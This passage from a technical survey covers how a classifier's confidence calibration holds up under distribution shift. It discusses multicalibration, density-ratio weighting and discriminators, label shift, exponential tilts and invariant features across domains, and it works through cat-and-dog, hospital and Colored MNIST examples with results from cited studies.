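Each h assigns a weight, which may be negative, to each pair of input and confidence. The condition requires the model's confidence to nearly equal its accuracy after any reweighting in the family.

To see why calibration carries over to new targets, take a target with density ratio w(x), under covariate shift and with overlap. Let u(v) be 1 at confidence levels where the target accuracy exceeds v and −1 at the others. Reweighting the source by w gives target averages, so

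E_S[w(X) u(s(X)) (R − s(X))] = E_T[u(s(X)) (R − s(X))] = E_T|g_T(s(X)) − s(X)| = CE_T

If the product w·u belongs to W, the left side is at most α, so CE_T ≤ α. The developer never has to see the target. The weights need to depend on the confidence as well as the input, because u does. If they depend only on the input, the condition weakens to multiaccuracy. The average confidence on the target then matches the accuracy, but errors at different confidence levels can still cancel.

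The guarantee weakens as the weights grow. Suppose the family contains only functions between −1 and 1, and the target consists of a group that makes up a share p of the source. The density ratio is then 1/p on the group, so the guarantee becomes α/p. With a tolerance of α = 0.01, the calibration error could be as large as 0.2 for a group that makes up 5% of the source.

If W contains only functions of the confidence, multicalibration is ordinary calibration. If W contains every function between −1 and 1, the developer can choose the weight 1 where c(x) > s(x) and −1 elsewhere, and the condition becomes E_S|s(X) − c(X)| ≤ α, which is approximate pointwise calibration. Useful families lie in between. For the cat and dog model, a family that includes functions of lighting is enough to reveal the problem, because giving weight 1 to night photographs and 0 to the rest yields 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.8)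 = −0.1. Meeting a small tolerance then requires lowering the confidence at night and raising it by day, which is the same repair as dividing the inputs by lighting.

An algorithm can find such corrections by searching the family for a weight function that violates the condition, adding a small multiple of that function to the model's confidence, and repeating until it finds no violation. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the step size equals the tolerance α, each correction lowers the Brier score by at least α². The score starts at 1 or less, so the algorithm makes at most 1/α² corrections, or 400 when α is 0.05. This count assumes exact access to the source distribution.

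### Evidence for multicalibration under shift

Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, applied the idea to estimating an average outcome, such as a disease rate, in a population without labels. The usual approach estimates a propensity score, the probability that a person with given features belongs to the source sample rather than the target, and uses it to reweight the labeled source data. An analyst has to repeat both steps for every new target. Kim and colleagues instead train one predictor on source data and average its predictions over the target's inputs.

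They define a predictor as universally adaptable if, for every target, its error is at most slightly larger than the error from reweighting with the best propensity score in a chosen class. They prove that multiaccuracy over the corresponding weights is enough. When the outcome is whether a model's prediction is right, the theorem applies to estimating the model's accuracy on the target. The guarantee is only relative to reweighting, so if no propensity score in the class describes the target well, reweighting can fail badly and the multicalibrated predictor may fail about as badly. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, report that in empirical work, including their own, such predictors perform as well as reweighting and often better.

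Ye and Li also prove what happens when the target's density ratio lies outside the family. The extra error is proportional to the distance between w and the nearest ratio that the family does cover. For calibration, the derivation above gives a simple version. If w̃ is a ratio in the family, replacing w by w̃ changes the left side by at most the average of |w − w̃|, because R − s(X) is never larger than 1 in size. Therefore

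CE_T ≤ α + E_S|w(X) − w̃(X)|

Suppose the developer has corrected the cat and dog model for lighting. In the source data, 80% of the night photographs are floodlit, with a correctness rate of 0.65, and 20% are moonlit, with a rate of 0.4. The target has the same share of night photographs, but 30% of them are moonlit. The bound is then 0.1, while the calibration error is about 0.013. When the true shift differs only slightly from the assumed family of shifts, the calibration error is limited and may be much smaller than the bound.

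In practice, the search for violations usually relies on boosting, which adds up many simple models such as small decision trees. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which each round trains trees on the inputs and the model's current prediction. The trees can then find badly calibrated regions without a list of groups. Companies already use such methods at web scale. On the training data, the lowest multicalibration error reached in T rounds falls at least as fast as 1/√T.

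Their guarantee for new data from the same distribution is much weaker. Under additional conditions, the error bound is of order (p/n)^(1/6) for n examples and p possible simple models. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes a million examples for each of the p models. The method may do much better than this bound, but in their experiments it needed early stopping on held-out data to avoid fitting noise.

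Ye and Li tested several search methods in simulations where the target reweights the source in nonlinear ways not specified in advance. Corrections that were constant or linear in the inputs helped little, while decision trees substantially reduced both the bias and the squared error. Ye and Li suggest building the expected shifts into the family when they are known and using a flexible family such as trees otherwise. Flexibility has a drawback, since correcting for more groups and dividing the confidence more finely slightly increased the prediction error, especially when each cell contained few examples.

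A developer can use labeled source data to check whether a model is multicalibrated over a chosen family, but not whether the target's density ratio lies in or near that family. More flexible trees also cannot make up for missing variables. In the simulations, when the search had no access to two group variables that stood for sex and ethnicity, the average bias within those groups barely improved with any method. A developer faces the same limit if the photographs carry no record of the lighting and the model cannot infer it from the pixels.

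## What unlabeled target inputs add

The methods of the last section protect a model against shifts that the developer has to imagine in advance. Once people use the model, she can collect thousands of target inputs before anyone labels one. With enough of them, she knows the target's input distribution, P_T(X). She can then compare it with the source's to find the density ratio w(x) wherever the source puts probability, and the share of target inputs that the source never covers. She still hasn't observed how often the model is right on these inputs, so she needs an assumption that links the target's labels to the source's.

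### Weighting the source labels

Suppose that covariate shift and overlap hold, and let R again be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The target accuracy at confidence v is the average of c(x) over the target inputs that receive v. Overlap lets us write the target probability of each input as w(x) times its source probability, so the target average becomes a weighted source average:

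g_T(v) = E_S[w(X) c(X) | s(X) = v] / E_S[w(X) | s(X) = v]

The denominator accounts for how much more common the whole confidence level becomes. Covariate shift makes c the same function in both domains, and the average of R over source examples at x is c(x), so R can replace c(X). Subtracting v from both sides gives

g_T(v) − v = E_S[w(X) (R − v) | s(X) = v] / E_S[w(X) | s(X) = v]

The left side is the gap between accuracy and confidence on the target, and the right side is the same gap on the source with each example weighted by w(x). Source labels determine R and the two sets of inputs determine w, so together they identify the target's calibration error.

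The cat and dog model has confidence 0.8 on every photograph, but it is right on all daylight photographs and 60% of night ones. If the share of daylight photographs falls from 50% in the source to 10% in the target, w is 0.2 for daylight photographs and 1.8 for night ones. The weighted accuracy is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.6 = 0.64, which is the true target accuracy. Without target inputs, the developer knew only that it lay between 0.6 and 1.

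The same step works for any average. Pampari and Ermon apply it to the loss that a recalibration method minimises. The average loss on the target equals the average source loss weighted by w(x), so a developer can fit a temperature to weighted source labels. For the cat and dog model, the weighted fit gives T = 2.4, which lowers the confidence from 0.8 to 0.64. A single temperature cannot correct every confidence level separately, so in general the weighted fit reduces the target loss without guaranteeing calibration.

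Weighting is one of two routes to the same quantity. The other is to estimate the correctness rate from source labels and average the estimate over target inputs. Both appear in Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, which treats the average loss of a fixed model on a new population. Their setting is harder in one respect, because source labels may be missing selectively. A hospital, for instance, may learn the outcomes only of patients whom doctors chose to test. If that choice depends only on recorded features, if every kind of patient has some chance of a test, and if covariate shift and a bounded density ratio hold, then

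E_T[μ(X)] = E_S[w(X) · (D/π(X)) · loss]

Here μ(x) is the expected loss at x, D is 1 if the source outcome is known, and π(x) is the probability that it is known. Estimating the left side requires a model of the loss, while estimating the right side requires weights instead. Ulichney and Coston combine the two in one estimator. In experiments with eICU, a database of electronic health records, its estimates were closer to the true target loss than those of methods that corrected for only the shift or only the missing labels.

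Unlabeled inputs help a little even when nothing has shifted. In *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) combine a small labeled sample with a large unlabeled one from the same distribution. They prove that for large samples the variance of the estimate is never higher than with the labels alone. At best, the unlabeled inputs remove the part of the variance that comes from which inputs happened to be sampled. For the accuracy of the cat and dog model, the variance per label could fall from 0.16 to 0.12, as if the developer had a third more labels.

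### Getting the weights from a classifier

For images or long records, estimating P_S(x) and P_T(x) separately and dividing one by the other rarely works. A common alternative is to train a second classifier, a discriminator, to tell source inputs from target inputs. Suppose the developer pools equal numbers of each, and let d(x) be the probability that an input x in the pool came from the source. By Bayes' theorem

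d(x) = P_S(x) / (P_S(x) + P_T(x)) = 1 / (1 + w(x))

so w(x) = 1/d(x) − 1. In the cat and dog example, the pool contains 50 source photographs taken in daylight for every 10 target ones, so d is 0.83 and w is 0.2. At night there are 50 for every 90, so d is 0.36 and w is 1.8. If the pool contains n_S source and n_T target inputs, the developer multiplies the result by n_S/n_T.

Training a discriminator needs no human labels, since the developer knows whether each input came from the source or the target. But the weights are correct only if the discriminator is itself pointwise calibrated, meaning that its probability is right at each input. Small errors matter most where source inputs are rare. If the true d(x) is 0.01, the weight is 99, but a discriminator that outputs 0.02 gives a weight of 49.

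### A guarantee for weighted bins

Gupta and colleagues separate the two steps in order to locate the assumptions. They first suppose that the developer knows w exactly and that it lies between two positive numbers L and U. She divides the confidences into B bins with roughly equal numbers of source examples. In each bin she computes the weighted fraction of correct predictions, Σ w(X_i) R_i / Σ w(X_i). Their Theorem 7 states that, with probability at least 1 − α, every bin's estimate is within

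C · (U/L)² · √(B ln(6B/α) / (2n))

of the bin's target accuracy, once the number n of source labels is large enough. C is a universal constant. Nothing else about the distribution matters, so the estimates converge to the right values for any source and target that meet the two conditions.

The factor (U/L)² increases the number of labels the guarantee requires. If the density ratio runs from 0.5 to 2, the factor is 16, and keeping the bound the same size takes 256 times as many labels as without a shift. In the cat and dog example, U/L is 9, so the factor is 81, although the actual loss of precision is mild. The lower limit L also excludes targets that lack some kind of source input, which overlap alone would allow.

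Developers do not know w in practice, so they have to estimate it. Proposition 2 shows that calibration still holds in the limit if the estimate's largest error over all inputs shrinks to zero as the number of unlabeled examples grows. Gupta and colleagues stress that consistent estimation of w always needs assumptions about the distributions, and that the problem is hopeless if w is unknown and arbitrarily irregular. The calibration step itself needs no distributional assumptions beyond covariate shift, so the difficulty lies in estimating w.

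### The methods of 2020

Three methods from 2020 apply weighting to neural networks. Pampari and Ermon first tested the weighting step with weights they knew to be correct. They mixed two classes of CIFAR-10 images in a ratio of 1 to 4 for the source and 4 to 1 for the target, then weighted the first class by 4 and the second by 0.25. Calibration error on the target was 12.4% with ordinary temperature scaling, 3.0% with weighted temperature scaling, and 2.7% with temperature scaling on target labels. They call this change in class ratio covariate shift. It is label shift by definition, but it is also covariate shift if each image can belong to only one class, because P(Y | X) then stays the same whatever the ratio.

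Adding random noise to the correct weights shrank the advantage, and with enough noise the weighted method did worse than no recalibration. Estimated weights gave mixed results for the same reason. They were tested on Office-Home, four collections of pictures of everyday objects in 65 classes, by moving a classifier between every ordered pair of collections and taking the weights from a discriminator. For Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the model's outputs, weighting lowered the calibration error in 11 of the 12 moves and left it unchanged in the other. For temperature scaling, it lowered the error in six moves and raised it in six. Platt scaling has many more parameters, so it may have fitted the source more closely and left more for the weights to correct.

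*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) bases its method on an upper bound for the squared calibration error on the target. The bound adds the weighted classification error on the source to a penalty for the discriminator's errors, and the penalty is multiplied by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the upper limit on the density ratio. If U is 10, the multiplier is 14,641, and an average squared error of 0.0001 in the discriminator adds about 1.5 to the bound. The squared calibration error cannot exceed 2, so the bound can guide training but guarantees little by itself.

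Park and colleagues train the discriminator, calibrate it with its own temperature, then fit the classifier's temperature to weighted source labels. Because the density ratio may be very large, they add a step that learns features from which a discriminator cannot distinguish source from target. The table gives calibration errors on the target, averaged over ten runs. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, and the last row uses pictures of office objects, either taken with a camera or from Amazon's catalogue.

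| Source → target | No correction | Temperature scaling | Weighted temperature scaling | Weighted, with aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 42.4% | 36.9% | 7.7% | 10.6% |
| MNIST → USPS | 21.3% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 10.9% |
| MNIST → SVHN | 60.0% | 10.3% | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| Camera → Amazon | 35.1% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 21.3% |

Weighting alone helped greatly in the first row but did worse than ordinary temperature scaling in the next two. In the last row it changed almost nothing, while ordinary temperature scaling nearly doubled the error of the untouched model. The full method beat ordinary temperature scaling in every row, but a model with an error of 10 to 20% is far from calibrated. Its results also varied between runs on the same data, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points for MNIST → SVHN. Park and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, whose weights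 for individual source examples changed drastically from run to run.

Wang and colleagues proposed the third method, TransCal, which adds a bias correction to importance weighting. In several of Dong and colleagues' later tests, it barely improved calibration. When the target was SVHN, TransCal changed the calibration errors of three networks from 61.9%, 68.2% and 80.8% to 63.7%, 59.4% and 72.9%.

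### Comparing averages instead of weighting

Later methods are designed to avoid unstable weights. DRL (2023) trains for the worst case over a set of distributions, and PseudoCal (2024) blends pairs of inputs into artificial labeled examples that stand in for the target. Dong and colleagues point out that PseudoCal works only to the extent that the artificial examples resemble the real target.

Their own 2026 method, the expectation consistency loss, builds on their theorem that a model keeps its accuracy at a confidence level exactly when the average correctness rate at that level is the same in both domains. The training loss measures how far the two averages differ:

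1. Train an extra output layer, the label head, on the source labels to estimate P(Y | X). The rest of the network stays fixed during this step.
2. Group source and target inputs by the confidence that the classifier gives them.
3. In each group, average the label head's estimates over the source inputs and again over the target inputs.
4. Take the difference between the two averages, weight it by the group's share of target inputs, and add up the groups.
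5. Train the classifier on the usual classification loss plus this sum.

Assigning each input to a single group would prevent gradient-based training, so the method splits each input across several groups, giving more weight to those whose confidence is closer to its own. Small batches would also bias the gradient, because noise in two averages tends to make the difference between them look larger than it is. The method therefore keeps running estimates of the averages across batches.

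For the cat and dog model, suppose the label head has learned the true correctness rates, 1.0 by day and 0.6 at night. All photographs have confidence 0.8, and the label head's estimates average 0.8 on the source and 0.64 on the target, so the loss is 0.16. Training can reduce this loss to zero by giving daylight and night photographs different confidences, which the classification loss then pushes towards 1.0 and 0.6. No step divides by P_S(x), so a large density ratio causes no instability.

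Dong and colleagues tested the method on the same three digit collections, using two as the source and the third as the target. For one small network, LeNet-5, the average calibration errors over ten runs were:

| Target | No correction | TransCal | DRL | PseudoCal | Expectation consistency loss | Calibration on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.3% | 26.9% | 22.3% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 0.3% |
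| USPS | 22.9% | 21.8% | 15.5% | 8.9% | 8.1% | 1.5% |
| SVHN | 61.9% | 63.7% | 23.7% | 52.4% | 21.5% | 1.0% |

The new loss did best among the methods without target labels in eight of nine combinations of target and network, and accuracy never changed by more than about two percentage points. On SVHN, however, the remaining error was still twenty times the error achieved with target labels (last column).

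The label head may account for much of the remainder. It learns only from source labels, so it has to extrapolate on inputs that the source never covers. The label head, the loss and the trained classifier would be identical in the always-right and always-wrong worlds from the cartoon example. The head can also be wrong on inputs that the source covers. If it gave every photograph 0.8, as the classifier does, the averages would agree, the loss would be zero, and training would leave the model overconfident by 0.16. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to estimate the loss grows only like B/ε² for B groups and an error of ε, but their bound has no term for errors in the label head.

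### How many labels the weights use up

Even correct weights cost information. Suppose an input consists of 20 independent measurements, each normally distributed with variance 1. Each measurement has mean 0 in the source and 0.5 in the target. A shift of half a standard deviation in a single measurement would hardly matter. The developer has 10,000 labeled source examples and knows w exactly:

log w(x) = 0.5 · (x₁ + … + x₂₀) − 2.5

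If the outcomes have variance σ² and their spread is unrelated to the weights, a weighted average of n outcomes has a variance of about σ² Σw_i² / (Σw_i)². An ordinary average has σ²/n. The weighted sample is therefore worth

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² ≈ n / E_S[w²]

ordinary examples, a number known as the effective sample size. The approximation uses E_S[w] = 1. For one measurement, E_S[w²] is e^0.25, or 1.28. The measurements are independent, so the factors multiply, and for 20 of them the product is e⁵, or 148. The 10,000 labels are worth about 67.

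| Number of measurements | Effective sample size of 10,000 labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7,788 |
| 5 | 2,865 |
| 10 | 821 |
| 20 | 67 |
| 40 | fewer than 1 |

With 67 effective examples, an estimate of an accuracy near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05, compared with 0.004 for 10,000. If the developer divides the 67 among ten confidence bins, each bin has about seven, and the standard error in each rises to 0.15, which is too large to detect a calibration error of 5%.

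The loss arises because few source examples resemble typical target ones. Half of the target's probability lies in a region that contains only 1.3% of the source, or about 127 of the 10,000 examples, and a few very large weights dominate within that region. Pampari and Ermon use an existing bound on the variance of the weighted loss. The bound depends on a divergence between target and source, which in its simplest case is exactly E_S[w²].

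This is an estimation problem, so more labels solve it. An effective sample of 10,000 would take 1.5 million source labels with 20 measurements per input and 220 million with 40. The developer needs fewer labels if she knows that the model's confidence and correctness depend on only one of the measurements. She can then weight by that measurement's density ratio alone, which gives her 10,000 examples an effective sample size of 7,788.

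### When overlap fails in practice

The two normal distributions overlap completely, since both put some probability everywhere. But w is unbounded, so even with a single measurement they fall outside Theorem 7 of Gupta and colleagues. With more measurements, the distributions become so easy to tell apart that the overlap is of little practical use. The best possible discriminator is right 87% of the time with 20 measurements and 99.4% of the time with 100. With 100 measurements, E_S[w²] is about 70 billion, and no realistic source sample contains anything that resembles a typical target input.

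Photographs have far more dimensions than that. When a discriminator separates the two sets perfectly, d(x) is 1 at every source example, so every weight is zero and the source labels contribute nothing to the estimate. The developer then knows that almost all of the target is new, but the target accuracy can again be anything from 0 to 1. Park and colleagues came close to this on the move from MNIST to SVHN, where most source examples received weights near zero and the result depended on the few that did not.

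To restore overlap, both 2020 papers compute the weights on learned features instead of raw inputs, and choose features on which source and target look alike. The effective sample size grows, but the derivation now requires P(Y | features) to be the same in both domains, which covariate shift on the inputs does not imply. In the cat and dog example, source and target differ only in the share of daylight photographs, so a feature map that makes them indistinguishable has to discard the lighting. All the weights then equal 1, and the confidence stays at 0.8 while the accuracy on the target is 0.64. Aligned features did reduce the calibration error in three of the four rows of Park and colleagues' table, so this harm does not always occur, but the developer cannot tell from the features alone whether it has. Pampari and Ermon expect such features to reduce the bias of ordinary recalibration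 but not to remove it.

### Assuming label shift instead

Under label shift, the developer needs far less than a density ratio over inputs. Let C_ij be the share of class j that the model assigns to class i, which she can measure on the source. These shares also hold in the target, because the inputs within each class keep their distribution, so the frequency q_i with which the model predicts class i there is

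q_i = Σ_j C_ij π_j

where π_j is the unknown share of class j. She counts the predictions on unlabeled inputs to get q and solves the equations for π. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, credits this confusion-matrix estimate to Lipton and colleagues (2018).

In the earlier hospital example, 10% of patients are ill, and a symptom appears in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. At a second hospital, 44% of patients show the symptom. Let π be the share of patients there who are ill. Treating the symptom as a prediction of illness gives 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.44, so π = 0.4. The share of ill patients is 4 times that at the first hospital, and the share of healthy patients is two thirds of that at the first. For a patient with the symptom, the developer multiplies the old probabilities, 0.31 ill and 0.69 healthy, by these ratios and rescales them to sum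 to 1. The new probability of illness is 0.73, so the confidence in the answer "healthy" should be 0.27.

The correction needs no weights over high-dimensional inputs. The model's list of class probabilities is a function of the input, so under label shift its distribution within each class is also the same in both domains. By Bayes' theorem, the target probability of each class given that list is the source probability times the ratio of target to source class frequencies, rescaled to sum to one. If the whole list matches the true frequencies on the source, which is the canonical condition, the corrected list therefore matches them on the target. With ten classes, the developer has to estimate nine numbers. Top-label calibration alone is not enough, because the correction uses every class probability.

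The estimate becomes unstable when the model barely distinguishes the classes. With shares of 80% and 20%, an error of 0.01 in the measured frequency of the symptom changes the estimated share of ill patients by 0.017. With shares of 52% and 48%, the same error changes it by 0.25. If the shares are equal, the equation holds for every π, so no number of unlabeled patients would determine it.

### Exponential tilts

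Covariate shift lets the weights depend only on the input, and label shift lets them depend only on the class. An exponential tilt allows both:

w(x, y) = exp(α_y + θ_y · t(x)) / Z

Here t(x) is a list of features of the input, each class y has its own coefficients α_y and θ_y, and Z is a constant that makes the target probabilities sum to 1. The model describes a covariate shift when every class has the same coefficients, and a label shift when every θ_y is zero. Maity and colleagues introduced the method for classification in 2023, and Choi uses the fitted weights to adjust prediction sets.

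The developer fits the coefficients without target labels by choosing those whose implied distribution over inputs is closest to the target inputs she has observed. Each choice of coefficients implies such a distribution because averaging the tilt at x over the source's class probabilities at x gives how much more or less common x is in the target than in the source. The weights are identified if no other choice in the family implies the same input distribution with a different joint ratio.

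This condition can fail in ordinary cases. If inputs are independent of classes in the source, a change in class frequencies leaves the inputs unchanged. Ambiguity also arises when the inputs are informative. In one of Choi's examples, an input V lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome is positive with log-odds −2 + 3V. Choi proves that if the family of shifts allows the tilt on a positive or negative outcome to vary with V, its shifts come in pairs with identical target inputs. The case of no shift is paired with a shift that changes the log-odds to 2 − 3V. At V = 0, the probability of a positive outcome is 0.12 without the shift and 0.88 with it. A model that answers "negative" there with confidence 0.88 is calibrated without the shift and right 12% of the time with it, but the target inputs match the source inputs in both cases.

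If the developer assumes that the tilt on the outcome does not vary with V, the inputs determine the shift. Choi tested this restricted family on simulated data, with prediction sets meant to cover 90% of target outcomes. Under a shift in both inputs and outcomes, unadjusted sets covered 75.5%. Weights based on the inputs alone raised this to 81.5%, because the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed too. Weights from the fitted tilt gave 90.4%. Coverage with the fitted tilt fell to 81.9% when the inputs were only weakly informative about the outcome, and to 72.7% when they were uninformative. Coverage with the true weights stayed close to 90% throughout, so the losses came from estimating the tilt.

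The fitted tilt can also adjust the model's class probabilities, which recalibration requires. This proved more fragile than reweighting the labeled examples. In a simulated three-class problem where the tilt was identified, reweighting alone gave 92.4% coverage, and adjusting the probabilities as well reduced it to 81.4%. With the true tilt, both methods gave 90.3%. Experiments on real data showed no consistent benefit. Choi leaves open how a developer could decide from source labels and target inputs whether to make the adjustment.

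### Why the inputs cannot test the assumption

A developer can calibrate a model with the same unlabeled inputs by assuming covariate shift, label shift or a tilt, but for most data the three assumptions give different models. More unlabeled inputs do not settle which assumption is right, because they only determine P_T(X) more precisely, and any P_T(X) can occur with any conditional distribution P_T(Y | X). Each assumption describes a possible target with exactly the inputs that the developer observed.

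The data can still refute some assumptions. Under label shift, the share of patients with the symptom has to lie between 20% and 80%, since it is a weighted average of those two rates. If 90% of the second hospital's patients have the symptom, label shift does not hold. Similarly, a developer can reject a family of tilts if none of its members reproduces the distribution of target inputs, though a flexible family will seldom fail this test. When overlap holds, target inputs cannot refute covariate shift, because combining them with the source's P(Y | X) always gives a target that satisfies the assumption. Ulichney and Coston list covariate shift among the assumptions that observable data cannot test directly, and they run experiments to see how violating it affects their estimates.

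Passing the test does not confirm an assumption either, because covariate shift and label shift can both fit the same unlabeled records. A low weighted calibration error is not evidence for covariate shift, because the calculation assumes it. At the second hospital, the weighted source data would make the answer "healthy" look calibrated for patients with the symptom even if the only change were that the disease had become more common.

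## Assuming a relation that stays invariant across domains

A developer with labeled data from several domains can see how the relation between inputs and labels varies across them. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of twenty hospitals that share a diagnostic model for brain scans, and a twenty-first that joins later. The new hospital supplies no data in advance, not even unlabeled scans. The developer can link it to the other twenty by assuming that some features of the input have the same relation to the label in every hospital.

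### Invariant features

A representation Φ(x) is any function of the input x, such as one measurement, a list of features that a network computes, or the whole input. It is invariant over a set of domains if

P_e(Y = y | Φ(X) = z) = P_e′(Y = y | Φ(X) = z)

for every class y, every two domains e and e′ in the set, and every value z that occurs in both. Covariate shift is the special case in which Φ(x) is the whole input. A smaller Φ can be invariant even when covariate shift fails, because the features it leaves out may change their relation to the label.

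*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting lung cancer from health records. Smoking habits differ between hospitals, but the effect of smoking on cancer stays the same. The marks that technicians put on X-rays may correlate with cancer in one hospital but not in another.

Write η_y(z) for the shared probability of class y given Φ(X) = z. Let the model predict the most probable class given the features, with confidence s(x) = max_y η_y(Φ(x)). Now take a new domain where the same relation holds and where the features take only values that the source domains cover. In that domain

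P_T(prediction is right | Φ(X) = z) = max_y η_y(z)

and the right side is the confidence of every input with features z. Averaging over all z at confidence v gives g_T(v) = v, so the model is calibrated on the target.

The proof requires overlap in the features but not in the inputs. For example, a cartoon may look unlike every source photograph but have an outline similar to some of theirs. The correctness rate c(x) at a given input can also change between domains, as long as its average over inputs with the same features stays the same. If a share π of target inputs has features outside the observed range, the two-worlds bound of π/2 applies again.

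### Shape and color

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a test case in which the task is to decide whether a handwritten digit is in the range 0–4 or 5–9. Because some labels are flipped at random, the digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time in every domain. Each image is also red or green, and the color agrees with the label at a rate that can differ between domains.

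Suppose first that the color agrees with the label 90% of the time in both source domains and 10% of the time in the target. The source domains differ only in something irrelevant, such as the thickness of the pen strokes. Shape and color are independent given the label.

| Features the model uses | Confidence | Accuracy in both source domains | Accuracy in the target | Calibration error in the target |
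|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.75 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Color | 0.90 | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.96 if they agree, 0.75 if not | 90% | 10% | 0.71 |

In both source domains, all three models are calibrated and all three sets of features appear invariant. Nothing in the source data favors shape, and a developer who chose by accuracy would choose color. In a different target, where color still agreed with the label 90% of the time but shape only 10%, the shape model would have a calibration error of 0.65 and the color model would have none.

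According to *Fishr* (2021), color in the actual dataset agrees with the label 90% of the time in one source domain and 80% in the other. Because this relation differs between the domains, the developer can exclude color. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that any two different domains from this family leave only two invariant predictors, one that depends on shape alone and one that ignores the input.

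### Calibration in every source domain

Wald and colleagues treat the model's own output as the representation, which lets a developer test for invariance without inspecting features. If a two-class model is calibrated in every source domain, its output has the same relation to the label in all of them. Conversely, if that relation is the same in every source domain, a single adjustment of the output values calibrates the model in all of them without raising its squared error.

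Suppose a model gives some patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, and the true rate among them is 0.85 in one hospital and 0.95 in another. If each hospital contributes the same number of these patients, the model is calibrated at that score on the pooled data. The difference between the hospitals suggests that the model relies on something that is not stable across hospitals.

Calibration in several domains also extends to their combinations. For a fixed model, let G_k(v) be the share of inputs in domain k that receive confidence v, multiplied by the gap between accuracy and confidence there. The model is calibrated in domain k when G_k(v) is zero at every v, and its calibration error is the sum of |G_k(v)| over v. If the target is a weighted combination of source domains, P_T = Σ_k a_k P_k, then G_T(v) = Σ_k a_k G_k(v), and therefore

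CE_T ≤ Σ_k |a_k| · CE_k

The weights may be negative, provided the result is still a probability distribution. In Colored MNIST every probability is a linear function of the rate at which color and label agree, so

P_10% = 8 · P_80% − 7 · P_90%

A model that is calibrated in both source domains is therefore also calibrated in the target, even though the target is very different from any mixture of the two.

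The weights also determine how much a small error can grow. A model trained on the two source domains together uses both features, with a confidence of 0.94 when shape and color agree and 0.65 when they do not. It is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, and its calibration error in each source domain is 0.043, which many developers would accept. In the target the error is 0.64, which is 15 times as large. This factor is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, 8 and −7. If the color had agreed 90% of the time in one source domain and 89% in the other, the factor would be 159. Two nearly identical source domains are therefore of little use, even though in principle they identify the same thing as two that differ more.

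### How many domains are needed

The developer needs more domains when features can change in more ways. Suppose a model uses two normally distributed measurements to distinguish two equally common classes, with class means on either side of zero. For the stable measurement, the means are 1.5 apart and the variance is 1 in every domain. For the unstable one, the means are 2 apart with variance 1 in the first source domain, and 3 apart with variance 2 in the second.

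The model adds twice the stable measurement to the unstable one and uses the sum t as its log-odds for class 1. By Bayes' theorem, the true log-odds given t are td/v, where d is the difference between the class means of t and v is its variance. In the first domain, d = 2 × 1.5 + 2 = 5 and v = 4 × 1 + 1 = 5. In the second, both are 6, so the model is calibrated in both domains even though it relies on the unstable measurement. If that measurement reverses in the target, so that its class means differ by −2 with variance 1, then d falls to 1 while v is 5, and a confidence of 0.88 corresponds to an accuracy of only 0.60.

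This model would usually be miscalibrated on a third source domain. If the unstable measurement has weight w, calibration requires the distance between its class means, minus w times its variance, to be the same in every domain. If we plot distance against variance, the domains must therefore lie on a line of slope w. A suitable w nearly always exists for two domains but rarely for three, because three points rarely lie on one line.

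Wald and colleagues prove more generally that, with d unstable features and more than 2d source domains, a linear classifier calibrated in every domain gives each unstable feature a weight of zero, except in degenerate cases. They prove a similar result for a regression problem in which the causes of the outcome also undergo covariate shift, provided there are more domains than unstable features and at least three more domains than causes.

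Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a closely related model. They show that when there are at least as many unstable features as source domains, some predictor uses unstable features, satisfies the invariance condition in every source domain, and makes fewer errors there than the best predictor based on stable features. A learner that minimises source error will therefore select it. They expect complex data such as images to have far more unstable features than there are domains.

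They also state that, under mild conditions, one more domain than there are unstable features is enough. The example above, with two domains and one unstable feature, seems to contradict this. The model that uses the unstable feature passes the invariance condition and is right 87% and 89% of the time, against 77% for the stable measurement alone. Wald and colleagues' requirement of more than 2d domains excludes the example.

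No number of domains is enough if the target belongs to a different family. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous path of domains along which an invariance holds throughout the first quarter, which contains infinitely many domains, but fails further on. They also show that almost any two domains suffice if there are finitely many inputs and labels and the probabilities are analytic functions of position on the path, meaning that their values on any short stretch determine them everywhere. Colored MNIST meets the analyticity condition by construction, but a developer with data from twenty hospitals would have to assume it.

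### Training a model to be invariant

*Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes learning a representation for which one classifier is the best choice in every source domain. Because this is hard to optimise, the paper also introduces a simpler version, IRMv1, which adds a penalty for each domain. The penalty is zero when multiplying the model's output by a constant would not reduce the loss in that domain.

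The penalty imposes one condition per domain, whereas calibration imposes one at every confidence level, so errors at different levels can cancel in the penalty. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in both source domains, while color agrees with it 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. With a strong penalty, the method learns to answer by shape, but color still affects its confidence. The same happens with ordinary training, though color affects confidence less.

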